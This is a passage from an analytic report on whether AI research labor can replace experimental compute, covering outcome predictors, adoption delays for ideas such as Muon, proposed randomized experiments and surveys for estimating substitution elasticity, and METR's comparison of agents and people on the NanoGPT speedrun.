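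Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, built a predictor into an agent that does machine-learning research. With the predictor, the agent matched its usual 24-hour result in about 15 hours and used less than two-thirds of the budget for running experiments.

### How missed winners reduce the saving

Suppose a lab has 100 candidate ideas, 10 of which are worth adopting, and a large test of one idea takes 100 units of compute. Testing all of them takes 10,000 units. A predictor that uses 1 unit per idea lets the lab test only the 20 ideas it ranks highest. The lab then uses 2,100 units, 100 for the predictor and 2,000 for the tests, which is a saving of 79 percent.

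The predictor will probably rank some of the winners below the top 20. If it misses three, the lab has used 2,100 units of compute to find seven winners. To find ten, the lab would have to screen about 143 ideas and use about 3,000 units. That still saves 70 percent of the compute, but the lab has to come up with 43 percent more ideas, which takes labor.

| Winners among the top 20 | Compute per winner | Ideas needed for ten winners | Compute for ten winners |
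|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 210 | 100 | 2,100 |
| 8 | 263 | 125 | 2,625 |
| 7 | 300 | 143 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 420 | 200 | 4,200 |
| 2 (guessing) | 1,050 | 500 | 10,500 |

The accuracies measured so far fall in the middle of this table. If predicted and actual gains follow a joint normal distribution, a predictor with an R² of 0.49 identifies about seven of the ten winners. One that picks the better of two options 80 percent of the time, as the small models in *DataDecide* did, identifies about eight. One that does so 64 percent of the time, roughly the score of Wen and colleagues' system on unpublished ideas, identifies four or five. Even this last predictor would cut compute by more than half if the lab can produce twice as many ideas of the same quality. The lab loses more if the missed winners are its best ideas, such as those whose advantage shows only at large scale.

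The example also leaves out the experiments needed to build the predictor. For the 100-million-parameter model, Opus 5 used records of 320 earlier experiments, and each choice of 3 experiments from 16 saved 13. A lab would have to make about 25 such choices to offset the original 320. If it had already run those experiments for other reasons, the records would require almost no extra compute, but in a new line of research it might have to run experiments just to build the predictor.

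### Thinking harder or having more records

These tools are evidence that labor can replace compute only to the extent that labor makes them accurate. A lab with ten times the labor could skip more experiments if the accuracy comes from reasoning. But if it comes from records of past experiments, the predictions still depend on compute the lab used earlier.

Two of the studies found that records of past runs improve predictions much more than extra reasoning or tool use. Wang and colleagues compared Opus 5's ranking of experiments with the true ranking, using a correlation that equals 1 when the two agree perfectly. Without past results, raising the model's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting improved the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65. With past results, it reached 0.89 even at the lowest setting. Zhao and colleagues let models work as agents that could open files, run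 calculations and search the literature before making a forecast. The agents cost 2 to 18 times as much as a single answer. They improved forecasts by at most 0.11 on a scale where 0 means repeating the last observed value and 1 is perfect, and they made some forecasts worse. By contrast, showing GPT-5.6 Sol the full curves of three related runs cut its error on loss curves by 39 percent.

Bansal and colleagues found more benefit from reasoning. More reasoning raised R² from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra, but made little difference for two weaker models. With Opus 5.5's improvement, screening in the earlier example would catch about seven winners instead of six. Finding ten winners would then take 3,000 units instead of 3,500, not counting the extra reasoning.

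So reasoning currently replaces only a little of what experiments provide. An observer could repeat these comparisons on the same records with each generation of models. A growing benefit from extra reasoning would suggest that labor was becoming a better replacement for experiments. It would not prove that σ had risen, since a more capable model also supplies more labor in each answer.

### What outsiders can observe

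Published methods are the easiest sign to count. In 2025, Wen and colleagues presented what they described as the first benchmark for predicting which of two research ideas will work better, and several papers followed in 2026. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) found that language models pick the better of two solutions more often than chance, though far from perfectly. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains models to make the same kind of judgment and reports that they also work on Wen and colleagues' private test set. *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (2026) uses past records and low-compute pilot experiments to decide which full experiments to run. Large companies are involved too, since Wang and Foster and colleagues include researchers at Amazon and Meta. This growth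 shows interest in saving compute but not whether frontier labs rely on the methods, since a lab with an excellent predictor would have good reason to keep it secret.

Job postings could show whether labs are hiring people to forecast training results or maintain databases of experiments. An observer should count these as a share of all research postings, because a growing lab advertises more jobs of every kind. Job titles may be too vague to identify this work, since a "research engineer" might spend all day fitting scaling laws. Headcounts by team would be more reliable, as would data on how researchers divide their time, another metric that Chan and colleagues propose.

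OpenAI reports that several of its teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance declined in 2026, and one team stopped holding them so that it could work on other improvements. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also declined. This is mainly AI labor replacing human labor. Researchers who fix problems sooner may also waste less compute, but OpenAI doesn't report how much compute this saves.

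Records of what agents do are more useful. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a database of tasks in about 1,000 American jobs, divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating, and splits these into more than sixty tasks. It rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement), though Epoch AI describes the ratings as quite subjective.

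OpenAI used this scheme to classify the tokens its coding agents produced. Every category grew between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring runs grew notably after that. High-level planning remained a very small share of the total.

Epoch AI defines monitoring as catching problems and getting a run back on course. It puts decisions about what to continue, which would include early stopping, in a separate category called deciding. The growth in monitoring therefore suggests that agents are helping to fix runs that have gone wrong. There is no sign in OpenAI's figures that agents choose many of the experiments.

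A lab could let AI choose its experiments with little effect on the share of tokens spent on planning. An agent may write thousands of lines of code for one experiment, while Bansal and colleagues asked for only a predicted score and one line of reasoning. Epoch AI separated out tasks that require judgment, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe. A rising automation rating for that task would be a better sign that AI is choosing experiments than growth in planning tokens.

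### Why spending can mislead

A lab's spending on tools doesn't measure how much compute they save. In Zhao and colleagues' test, agents cost up to 18 times as much as a single answer and were hardly more accurate. A lab that replaced single answers with such agents would report a large increase in spending on prediction but save almost no additional compute.

Tools that work can also increase the use of compute. In the screening example, a predictor that catches seven of the ten winners lowers the compute needed to find each one from 1,000 units to 300. A lab with 10,000 units could then screen 476 ideas, test 95 of them, and find about 33 winners instead of 10. Since each chip now produces more discoveries, the lab might buy more chips. Similarly, Foster and colleagues' agent could save compute by stopping after 15 hours with its usual result, or use its full budget and raise its average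 score from 0.684 to as much as 0.729. So labor may be replacing compute in each discovery even if a lab's total experimental compute keeps growing after it adopts a good predictor.

### Accuracy across a widening gap in scale

A stronger measure is how accurately a lab can use small runs to predict the results of large ones for a given amount of compute, and whether that accuracy holds as the size gap widens. Suppose a lab's small runs are 1 percent of the size of a frontier run and predict 80 percent of comparisons correctly. If frontier runs grow 4.5-fold a year, small runs of the same size will be only about 0.05 percent of a frontier run two years later. If the lab still gets 80 percent right, its methods have improved. If accuracy has dropped to 65 percent, they haven't improved enough to offset the wider gap, however much the lab spent on them.

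Anyone can make part of this measurement with *DataDecide*, because Magnusson and colleagues released their models for testing new prediction methods. Its target size is fixed at 1 billion parameters, so researchers can use it to test whether predictions need less compute, but not whether they work for larger models. To test that, labs would have to record their predictions before each large run and later publish how many were right. Even a clear improvement would show only that experimental compute had become more productive, which can happen without any change in σ.

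Such a record would also have to cover rejected ideas, because a lab that tests only the ideas the predictor selects never learns which winners it missed. In the screening example, the lab could test 5 of the 80 rejected ideas at random, using another 500 units. If 3 of the 80 were winners, the lab would have only about an 18 percent chance of finding at least one. It would therefore need to combine results from many rounds of screening to estimate how many winners the predictor misses.

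## Timing ideas from first result to use in frontier models

A new idea usually starts with a small test and reaches a frontier model only after several larger ones. If labor is replacing compute, labs should need fewer of these intermediate tests, and ideas might reach frontier models sooner. Published papers contain many of the dates outsiders need to measure this delay. But the delay can also shorten for reasons unrelated to substitution, and a careless choice of which ideas to track can make it seem to have shortened when it hasn't.

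### Choosing and dating the ideas

An observer should fix the rule for choosing ideas before checking which ones were adopted. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), a comparison of companies' research, shows how to do this. It took ideas from a survey of language models, dated each one by its earliest publication, and checked whether the ten largest publicly documented language models of June 2023 used it. But a survey mostly covers ideas that have already caught on, so it would be better to sample ideas when they first appear, for example by picking 50 papers at random each year from those that report a compute saving over a well-tuned baseline.

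Each idea then needs three dates:

- The first working result is the earliest public paper or code release that shows a gain over such a baseline.
- The large-scale confirmation is the first test that uses at least 1 percent of the compute of a frontier run.
- The first frontier use is the earliest report of the idea in one of the ten largest documented models of the time.

An idea that lacks the last date stays in the sample as unfinished, along with the date when the observer last checked.

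The rule must also specify when a modified idea counts as a new one. For example, hyper-connections widen the path that carries information between a model's layers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a family of large open models, says that hyper-connections often made training unstable, so the models use a constrained version from *mHC* (2025). The wait was at most six months counting from the constrained version, but longer counting from the original. Many ideas have to be modified for larger models, so counting from the latest modification would leave out much of the wait.

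### Why unfinished cases must stay in the sample

Suppose 30 new ideas produce their first results each January. Ten of them reach a frontier model after 6 months, ten after 18 and ten after 30, and this pattern never changes. At the end of 2026, an observer averages the delays for the ideas that labs have adopted so far.

| Year of first result | Adopted by end of 2026 | Still waiting | Average wait of adopted ideas |
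|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 30 | 0 | 18 months |
| 2025 | 20 | 10 | 12 months |
| 2026 | 10 | 20 | 6 months |

The average wait for adoption seems to have fallen by two-thirds in two years, although labs are adopting ideas no faster than before. Slow ideas from 2026 haven't had time to be adopted, so only the fast ones enter the average. Including the ideas not yet adopted solves this, because the observer can then compare each year's ideas at the same age. Labs adopted a third of the ideas from every year within 6 months, and two-thirds of those from both 2024 and 2025 within 18 months. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard statistical tool, extends this comparison to the whole sample by counting, at each age, only the ideas that the observer has followed that long. It can also handle ideas that no lab ever adopts, which have no wait to average.

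Working backward from finished models creates the same bias. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pre-training ideas used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3 and traces each to its original paper. Because DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, an idea published that year can have taken at most a year to reach either model, while one from 2017 could have taken seven. The catalog is therefore better evidence about how much compute ideas needed than about trends in how long they took to be used.

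### Eight dated cases

Five of the ideas in the table come from Barnett's catalog. Rotary position embeddings encode the order of words. Grouped-query attention and multi-head latent attention reduce the memory a model needs while it runs. Fill-in-the-middle trains a model to complete gaps in a text, and multi-token prediction trains it to predict several tokens at once. The other cases are the Muon optimizer, constrained hyper-connections, and the changes an AI agent found in Karpathy's Autoresearch project. "Frontier use" is looser here than in the procedure and covers leading open models with published reports.

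| Idea | First result | Large-scale confirmation | Documented frontier use | Wait in months | Reported test compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary position embeddings | Feb 2021 | Unknown | Llama 3, July 2024, or earlier | Up to 42 | 1 × 10^20 |
| Fill-in-the-middle | July 2022 | June 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, Dec 2024, or earlier | Up to 29 | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| Grouped-query attention | May 2023 | Unknown | Llama 3, July 2024, or earlier | Up to 14 | 2 × 10^21 |
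| Multi-token prediction | Apr 2024 | Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, Dec 2024 | 8 | 5.6 × 10^23 |
| Multi-head latent attention | May 2024 | May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 0 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Muon | 2024 | Feb 2025 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 6–19 | 0.2–1 × 10^23 |
| Constrained hyper-connections | Dec 2025 | Unknown | DeepSeek-V4, by June 2026 | Up to 6 | Unknown |
| Agent-found changes (Autoresearch) | 2026 | None known | None known | Unfinished | Unknown |

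The waits appear to fall from years to months, but this is weak evidence of a real change. The earliest waits are upper limits, because Barnett doesn't say whether an earlier Llama or DeepSeek model used an idea first. The ideas are in the table because their histories are well documented, and an idea from late 2025 with a two-year wait could not yet appear as adopted. Barnett's catalog covers only pre-training, so the table has no methods from later training stages, such as group relative policy optimization, a form of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek-V4 used.

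There was no matching decline in compute. Among the ideas in Barnett's catalog that needed more than a negligible amount, the compute for the original experiments grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95 percent range of 1.86 to 3.38. Computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of that compute almost doubled annually. But if the compute for frontier runs grew 4.5-fold a year, the compute per idea fell by about 44 percent a year relative to it. Small experiments could have become more informative, or the researchers, some of them academics, might not have been able to get chips as fast as the leading companies could. Either way, this relative decline happened before AI agents did much research, so it can't be a response to cheap AI labor.

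There is little evidence yet on ideas found by AI agents. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had Codex and Claude agents compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and humans intervened about 100 times. A sample that included the results would treat them as unfinished cases, to be followed until a frontier model used one of them.

*No Second Run* (2026) describes a larger training effort, in which a new team trained a 30-billion-parameter model in three months and used agents to trace faults across two pilot runs and the main run. The agents helped resolve five faults involving different parts of the system in about a month. In one, a setting that balances work between parts of the model interacted badly with the optimizer. After the same amount of training data, the average benchmark score was 47.8 in the first pilot, 52.0 in the second and 56.8 in the main run. The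 team changed the data and the training recipe together, so the improvement can't be credited to the agents' fixes alone.

The team went from finding a fault to using the fix in at most a few months, but the testing took a lot of compute. The pilots processed 4 trillion tokens and the main run 11.8 trillion, so if the models were the same size, the pilots used about a third as much compute. *No Second Run* argues that small runs can't replace such pilots when a question involves the model's design, its data and the computing system together, because a study that could settle it would need as much compute as the run itself. This is the team's judgment from one project, whose model was far smaller than those at leading labs.

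### The tests Muon passed through

Muon has the best-documented path from small tests to a very large model. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, reported over 30 percent better use of training data and pointed to a comparison on a 124-million-parameter model. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, then compared it with AdamW, the standard optimizer, at increasing sizes. The compute figures below assume about six operations per active parameter per token. (Some of these models use only part of their parameters for each token.)

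| Test or model | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute per run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models | 0.4–1.5 billion | 9–39 billion | 0.2–3.5 × 10^20 |
| Long run of a small model | 0.8 billion | 100 billion | 4.8 × 10^20 |
| Comparison on Moonlight's design | 2.2 billion | 1.2 trillion | 1.6 × 10^22 |
| Full Moonlight run | 2.2 billion | 5.7 trillion | 7.7 × 10^22 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |

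Some of the intermediate tests were necessary. Muon's advantage shrank when the team trained a larger model on more data, because some of the model's weights grew too large. In the small model's long training run, the original Muon learned faster at first, but a version with weight decay, which keeps weights small, finished ahead of both the original and AdamW. In the five small models, the repaired Muon needed about 52 percent of AdamW's compute to reach the same error.

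In the comparison on Moonlight's design, Muon raised the score on one coding test from 29.3 to 37.2 but lowered the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 45.3 to 43.2. *Kimi K2* (Bai et al., 2025) then added another technique to keep training stable. So a predictor that replaced such tests would have to foresee failures that appear only in longer or larger runs, which is harder than ranking ideas that all work.

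How much compute the validation took depends on what counts as a test. The small comparisons add up to about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Adding the AdamW version of Moonlight, which the team trained only for comparison, brings the total to about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 0.6 percent of Kimi K2's training compute. Adding the full Moonlight run brings it to about 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 3 percent, but the team also released that model. None of these totals includes the search for good AdamW settings or any unreported failures.

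Testing of Muon continued after Kimi K2. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared it with AdamW on models of 30 and 72 billion parameters, using about 5 × 10^22 FLOP per run. One run per optimizer on each model would take about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, twice the higher total for Muon's original validation. The models contained components of a different design, called Mamba, and trained better when AdamW, rather than Muon, handled some of their weights. A lab can therefore still have a lot to test after a published success if its own models are different.

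### Why a shorter wait proves little

Suppose an idea has to pass three intermediate tests, each of which takes two months and 100 units of compute, and then waits four months for the next frontier run. The lab could shorten this ten-month delay in several ways.

| What changes | Wait in months | Lab's test compute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 300 |
| Better prediction makes two tests unnecessary | 6 | 100 |
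| Three times as many chips make each test three times as fast | 6 | 300 |
| The lab runs all three tests at once | 6 | 300 |
| A competitor publishes the results of two tests | 6 | 100 |
| The lab skips two tests to release its model sooner | 6 | 100, plus failures |

The wait falls to six months in every case. AI agents that write code faster would also shorten it by reducing the time needed to prepare each test. The compute the lab uses for tests is more informative than the wait, since it stays the same when the lab gets more chips or runs its tests in parallel. But it still doesn't distinguish copying or haste from better prediction. To rule out copying, the observer has to add the compute the competitor used, which brings the total back to 300 units. Ruling out haste requires including failures in full-size runs.

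The better measure is therefore validation compute per adopted idea. This is all the compute used to test a group of ideas after their first working results, including the ideas that are rejected, divided by the number that labs adopt. If a lab tests ten ideas with 300 units each and adopts two, it has used 1,500 units per adopted idea, though a paper about one of the adopted ideas might report only 300. Barnett's figures leave out compute used on rejected ideas because they cover only the experiments described in the papers that introduced successful ideas or confirmed that they worked. He suggests interviewing researchers to find out how much compute they used in total.

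Validation compute per adopted idea is a poor measure if the ideas vary in value. A lab that adopts twenty trivial changes in place of two important ones would seem to have become ten times more efficient at testing. Dividing validation compute by the total training compute that the ideas save corrects for this. It also helps to compare ideas of the same kind, because if labs adopted more ideas that are easy to test, validation compute per idea would fall even if each kind needed as much testing as before. A quarter of the ideas in Barnett's catalog took negligible compute to develop, often because they did the same calculation faster and didn't need a training run to show that the results were unchanged. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* separates advances that already help at small scale from those that help only with a lot of compute.

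Labs also test several ideas at once. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that combines a new version of constrained hyper-connections with several other components. If one large run tests five ideas together, the observer has to decide in advance how to divide the run's compute among them. An equal split is crude, but it avoids counting the same run five times.

### What each account predicts for validation compute

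Even with a fixed σ, cheaper labor should reduce the compute needed per adopted idea. In the CES formula, however, if σ is below 1, the compute needed can't fall below a certain minimum. That minimum is the inverse of the maximum research speedup, since a lab that can go at most 1.6 times as fast with the same compute needs at least 63 percent of that compute to keep its old pace. The table shows the compute needed per unit of research, as a percentage of its starting level, when the inputs have equal weights and only the price of labor relative to compute changes.

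| σ | Labor 10 times cheaper | Labor 1,000 times cheaper | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 73% | 64% | 63% |
| 0.71 | 50% | 25% | 18% |
| 1 | 32% | 3% | None |

Under the fixed-parameter account with σ at 0.4, validation compute per idea would soon stop falling, no matter how cheap labor became. Under the adaptive account, compute per idea would initially follow the first row, then drop below that row's floor as σ rose toward 1. An observer can look for this pattern without measuring cognitive labor, which most other signs require.

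A drop below the floor still wouldn't prove that σ had risen, because compute-saving methods or a larger extrapolation factor could also lower the floor. If near-frontier experiments are the relevant input, the observer should also measure validation compute as a share of the compute used in a frontier run. If ideas get harder to find, each one takes more compute, which could hide a real increase in σ.

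Barnett's trend is a rough baseline for such a comparison. If it continues, in 2028 the median idea that needs more than negligible compute will take about 10^24 FLOP to develop. If equally valuable ideas needed only 10^22 FLOP, that would be a striking break. Barnett expects that researchers who were short of compute would run smaller experiments, stop poor ones earlier and look for different kinds of ideas. This is close to the adaptive account, but his data come from a period when leading labs had plenty of compute, so they aren't a test of it.

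### Secrecy, rediscovery and the labs that publish

Closed labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't publish everything they use, and Barnett had to leave their models out. One of these labs may have used an idea in a frontier model long before anyone else published it. The public record could then show a one-year delay between the first published result and use in a frontier model, when there was actually no delay.

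A change in publishing habits can also look like faster adoption. DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in the DeepSeek-V2 report, so the recorded wait is zero, although the development work must have come earlier. If more labs held back ideas until a model was ready, the average wait would fall even if labs were adopting ideas no faster. Barnett found that DeepSeek had developed 5 of the 17 ideas he cataloged for DeepSeek-V3. An observer should therefore analyze a lab's own ideas separately from those it took from others.

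Several groups may also find the same idea independently. Liu and colleagues note that others added weight decay to Muon and discussed how to scale its updates at about the same time. If two groups run the same tests, the field has used twice the compute for one idea. Outsiders can't count any tests that a closed lab may have run a year earlier.

The labs that publish are often not the leaders. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that its best model is about three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. The V4 models also use DeepSeek-V3's multi-token prediction unchanged because it had already been validated in V3. Published reports may therefore understate how much compute leading labs need to validate ideas.

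A leading lab could provide better data from its internal records without revealing its ideas. For each idea, it would need the date of the first test, the size and outcome of every later test, and the date the idea entered a frontier model or the lab dropped it. An outside auditor could use those records to calculate validation compute per adopted idea and publish only the yearly totals. The records would have to start before agents took over much of the research to provide a baseline.

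## Testing the trade-off directly with experiments, surveys and sudden losses of compute

Even complete records show only what labs chose to do. Managers give more chips to the projects they expect to succeed, so comparing projects with many and few chips mixes the effect of compute with the managers' judgment. If the projects with ten times the compute would have produced twice as much even with equal compute, the estimated effect of compute will include that advantage.

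A lab can avoid this problem by choosing at random which teams get more compute. The teams will then differ, on average, only in their inputs. They work at the same time with the same methods, so biased technical change affects all of them alike. In trends over time, that change is hard to separate from σ. An accident that takes chips from some teams for reasons unrelated to their research can serve the same purpose.

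In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argued that theory and historical data had yielded most of what they could. They proposed randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much they innovated. They also proposed testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. They doubted that experiments would settle the debate, because a test at frontier size needs as much compute as a frontier run, and few organizations have that much.

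### Reading σ from four groups of teams

To measure σ, the experiment has to vary labor as well as compute, which takes four groups of teams. In the invented example below, one group has the baseline amount of both, one has ten times the labor, one has ten times the compute, and one has ten times both. The numbers are units of research progress, and the first round follows the CES formula with equal weights.

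| Group | First round (σ = 0.4) | Second round if σ is still 0.4 but compute is ten times as productive | Second round if σ has risen to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little of both | 10 | 15.5 | 10 |
| Ten times the labor | 15.5 | 100 | 31.6 |
| Ten times the compute | 15.5 | 15.9 | 31.6 |
| Ten times both | 100 | 155 | 100 |

In the first round, ten times the labor raises output by only about half, and so does ten times the compute, but the two together raise it tenfold. A simple check for complements is to multiply the output of the group with neither increase by that of the group with both, then compare the result with the product of the other two groups' outputs. The products are equal when σ is 1. Here they are 1,000 and about 240, so σ is below 1.

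To find the size of σ, let a be the output of the labor-rich group divided by that of the first group, c the same ratio for the compute-rich group, and n the factor by which the inputs differ. The CES formula then implies:

a^ρ + c^ρ = 1 + n^ρ

If a and c are both 1.55 and n is 10, then ρ = −1.5, or σ = 0.4. The experimenter doesn't need to know the weight on compute, because it drops out of the equation.

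Two groups would not have been enough to determine σ. Among the teams with plenty of labor, those with little compute produce 15.5 percent as much as those with a lot. This result fits a σ of 0.4 with equal weights on labor and compute, but it also fits a σ of 1 with a weight of 0.81 on compute. The group with plenty of compute but little labor makes it possible to distinguish the two cases, because it would produce 15.5 units in the first and about 65 in the second.

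The last group is needed because ten times the inputs may not yield ten times the output. Large teams are hard to coordinate and may duplicate work. Suppose the last group, with ten times both inputs, produces only 50 units, and each of the middle groups produces 22.4. The two products are then equal, so σ is 1. An analyst who skipped the last group and assumed it would produce 100 would have estimated σ at 0.64.

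A single round can't distinguish the fixed-parameter account from the adaptive one, since both allow σ to be 0.4 at first. The teams have to keep their allocations for months before the lab measures σ again, so that those with plenty of labor have time to develop methods that need little compute.

The second round also distinguishes a tenfold rise in the productivity of compute from a rise in σ to 1, which look identical in data on prices and spending. If compute has become ten times as productive, labor-rich teams now match what the best-supplied teams produced in the first round, because their small compute allocation is as productive as one ten times the size was then. But extra compute raises the output of teams short of labor only from 15.5 to 15.9. If σ has risen to 1, extra compute triples those teams' output. The equation gives a σ of 0.4 in the first case and 1 in the second.

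Keeping the groups separate for that long would be difficult. A team with little compute could read the results of a compute-rich team, and its output would then overstate how far labor can replace experiments. To prevent this, the lab would have to withhold results from some of its own researchers, which would slow its research.

The inputs also have to differ by a lot. With equal weights, doubling labor raises output by 30 percent if σ is 0.4 and by 41 percent if σ is 1. If teams with the same resources typically differ in output by a factor of about 1.6, an experiment that doubles inputs needs more than 1,000 teams to have an 80 percent chance of telling these two values of σ apart, compared with about 20 teams for one that multiplies inputs by ten.

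### Three designs, from expensive to cheap

Cunningham and colleagues call the σ estimates from Whitfill and Wu's price data inconclusive and suggest three ways for labs to improve on them. The best is to randomize how much research labor and experimental compute each team gets, though they note that this is expensive. If a lab ran the experiment for six months with ten teams of 2 researchers and ten teams of 20, pay alone would come to $33 million at $300,000 a year per researcher. No frontier lab has an obvious reason to spend that much and randomly reassign 220 researchers to measure a parameter.

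Their second design replaces the human labor with AI labor, which makes a tenfold difference affordable. A lab could give agents either $200 or $2,000 of tokens and either $200 or $2,000 of chip time, with five runs for each of the four combinations. The 20 runs would cost $44,000. The experimenter can also repeat the test exactly, which is impossible with people because they remember the first round. The result would describe AI labor of a particular quality, but forecasts of automated research are about AI labor anyway.

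Such agents probably wouldn't adapt as the adaptive account describes, because if every run starts from scratch, they can't build on methods that earlier runs invented. A second round would have to let some agents keep their notes and tools from months of work with little compute, and compare them with agents that kept theirs from months with plenty. If the second round also used a newer model, any change in σ could come from the model instead of the accumulated methods.

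The cheapest design is a survey. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same compute, twice the compute and the same researchers, or twice as much of both. These scenarios are the last three groups in the table, and today's lab is the first.

The answers would have to be implausibly precise. Suppose a manager expects 20 percent more progress from twice the researchers and 40 percent more from twice the compute. Then σ is about 0.58 if the answer to the third question is 80 percent, 0.88 if it is 70 percent, and 3.1 if it is 60 percent. An error of ten points from 70 percent could therefore make the two inputs look like either clear complements or strong substitutes.

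Asking managers about ten times the inputs would spread out their answers, but it would also be further from anything they have seen. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Managers have therefore seen people and chips double together, the scenario in the third question, but they have much less experience of one doubling without the other. Managers who want more chips also have a reason to exaggerate what chips would add.

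A survey may be more useful for tracking trends. If the same managers answered the same questions every six months, constant exaggeration would matter less. Asking each question about both the first month after the change and the second year would also help. A manager who expects labor to replace much more compute in the second year is predicting adaptation, or at least slow adjustment.

### What five researchers expected

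The closest thing to such a survey is Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that every employee had 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which would provide 900 times the cognitive labor while compute kept growing at its usual rate. The researchers then estimated how much faster one of their past projects would have gone, and how much faster the whole field would make three, ten and thirty years' worth of progress.

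Most of them named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said compute was already the bottleneck, because there was a backlog of jobs. Even so, their estimates of overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times the normal pace.

By the CES formula with equal weights, 900 times the labor doubles the pace if σ is 0.5 and multiplies it by 20 if σ is about 0.93. If compute's share is instead two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill guess, the same range of answers implies a σ between about 0.64 and 1.15. The low end of the interviews agrees with the manufacturing estimate, and the high end is close to or above the Cobb–Douglas value of 1. This conversion is crude because it treats a copy that thinks 30 times as fast as equivalent to 30 copies. The answers also cover years of progress, so they presumably include whatever adaptation the researchers expected.

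The reasons researchers gave are more informative than their numbers. Some expected little gain from choosing experiments better, because they thought people already do this well and noisy results limit further improvement. Others expected a large gain, and one suggested that the value of experiments follows a power law, so more thought would let labs run more of the few that matter most. The researchers also disagreed about whether many small experiments could replace large ones. One pointed out that training on human feedback works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so tests on the smaller models could have led a lab to reject it.

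Running time also differs somewhat from compute as a constraint. More chips will shorten an experiment that takes a month because the lab can spare only a few, but they may not help much if it takes that long because each training step has to wait for the one before. A researcher could truthfully call running time the main constraint in either case, but σ describes only the case where chips are scarce. The survey that Cunningham and colleagues propose handles this better, because its questions are directly about having more compute.

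Forethought acknowledges that the sample is small, comes from its own professional networks, and probably represents people who expect fast progress. The interviews also predate the coding agents that researchers now use daily. Repeating the questions would be worthwhile, since researchers have now seen their supply of labor grow and wouldn't have to imagine the whole increase.

### Agents and people on the same small problem

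METR (2026), which tests the abilities of AI systems, compared what people and AI agents achieve for the same money. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2.

METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which people and the agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. To estimate the human cost, METR interviewed two leading contributors and had a language model estimate the effort behind each record. It settled on 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1 percent cut in training time. METR started six AI models from a record set in March 2026, which had a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each run was limited to five days and $10,000, including tokens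 and chip time.

Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, at $3,300, followed by GPT-5.5 at $2,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, since their apparent gains disappeared when METR reran their solutions. Even the best models cut training time by only 1 to 1.5 percent. The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. The horizon for Opus 4.8 is $120 if a 1 percent improvement costs people $1,000, and $14,400 if it costs them $10,000.

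This design can't measure σ, because tokens and chip time share one budget. The curves show what another dollar buys but not whether a dollar of tokens could have replaced a dollar of experiments. METR did increase the supply of compute once, from one eight-chip machine in earlier runs to four in the final runs. It noticed that agents then spent money on tokens about twice as fast, because they waited less for results, and that their experiments seemed slightly more ambitious. But METR also gave the agents new tools for running experiments in parallel when it added the machines, and it describes these observations as anecdotal.

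The agents spent far more on experiments, relative to labor, than people did. Experiments made up about 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, or $2.30 to $9 for every dollar of tokens. The two human contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for their 25 records combined. If those records took 24 hours each, like the ones the contributors described in detail, the contributors spent less than 10 cents on compute for every dollar of their own time.

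This contrast is weak evidence that labor and compute are complements. Cheaper labor should raise the spending ratio when σ is below 1, but here the ratio reflects the setup more than the trade-off, because nobody was minimizing costs. METR gave the agents constant access to 32 chips and thinks they used them inefficiently. It also thinks a cheaper setup would probably not have raised the largest speedup the agents reached, which would mean that they ran out of good ideas before they ran out of compute.

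An experiment with separate budgets would have the same problem. If ten times the tokens and ten times the chip time together add almost nothing, all four groups will produce about the same output, and the results will fit any value of σ. An experimenter therefore needs a problem on which agents keep improving as their budget grows, with gains large enough to measure. Small gains take a lot of work to confirm. For an improvement of 1 percent, METR had to run each solution claimed as progress more than 40 times to separate real gains from noise.

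Newer models might do better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* points out that METR did not test Opus 5, which Anthropic says wastes less effort on dead ends. That could mean fewer wasted experiments, but METR would have to repeat its runs to find out.

### From 40-cent experiments to frontier research

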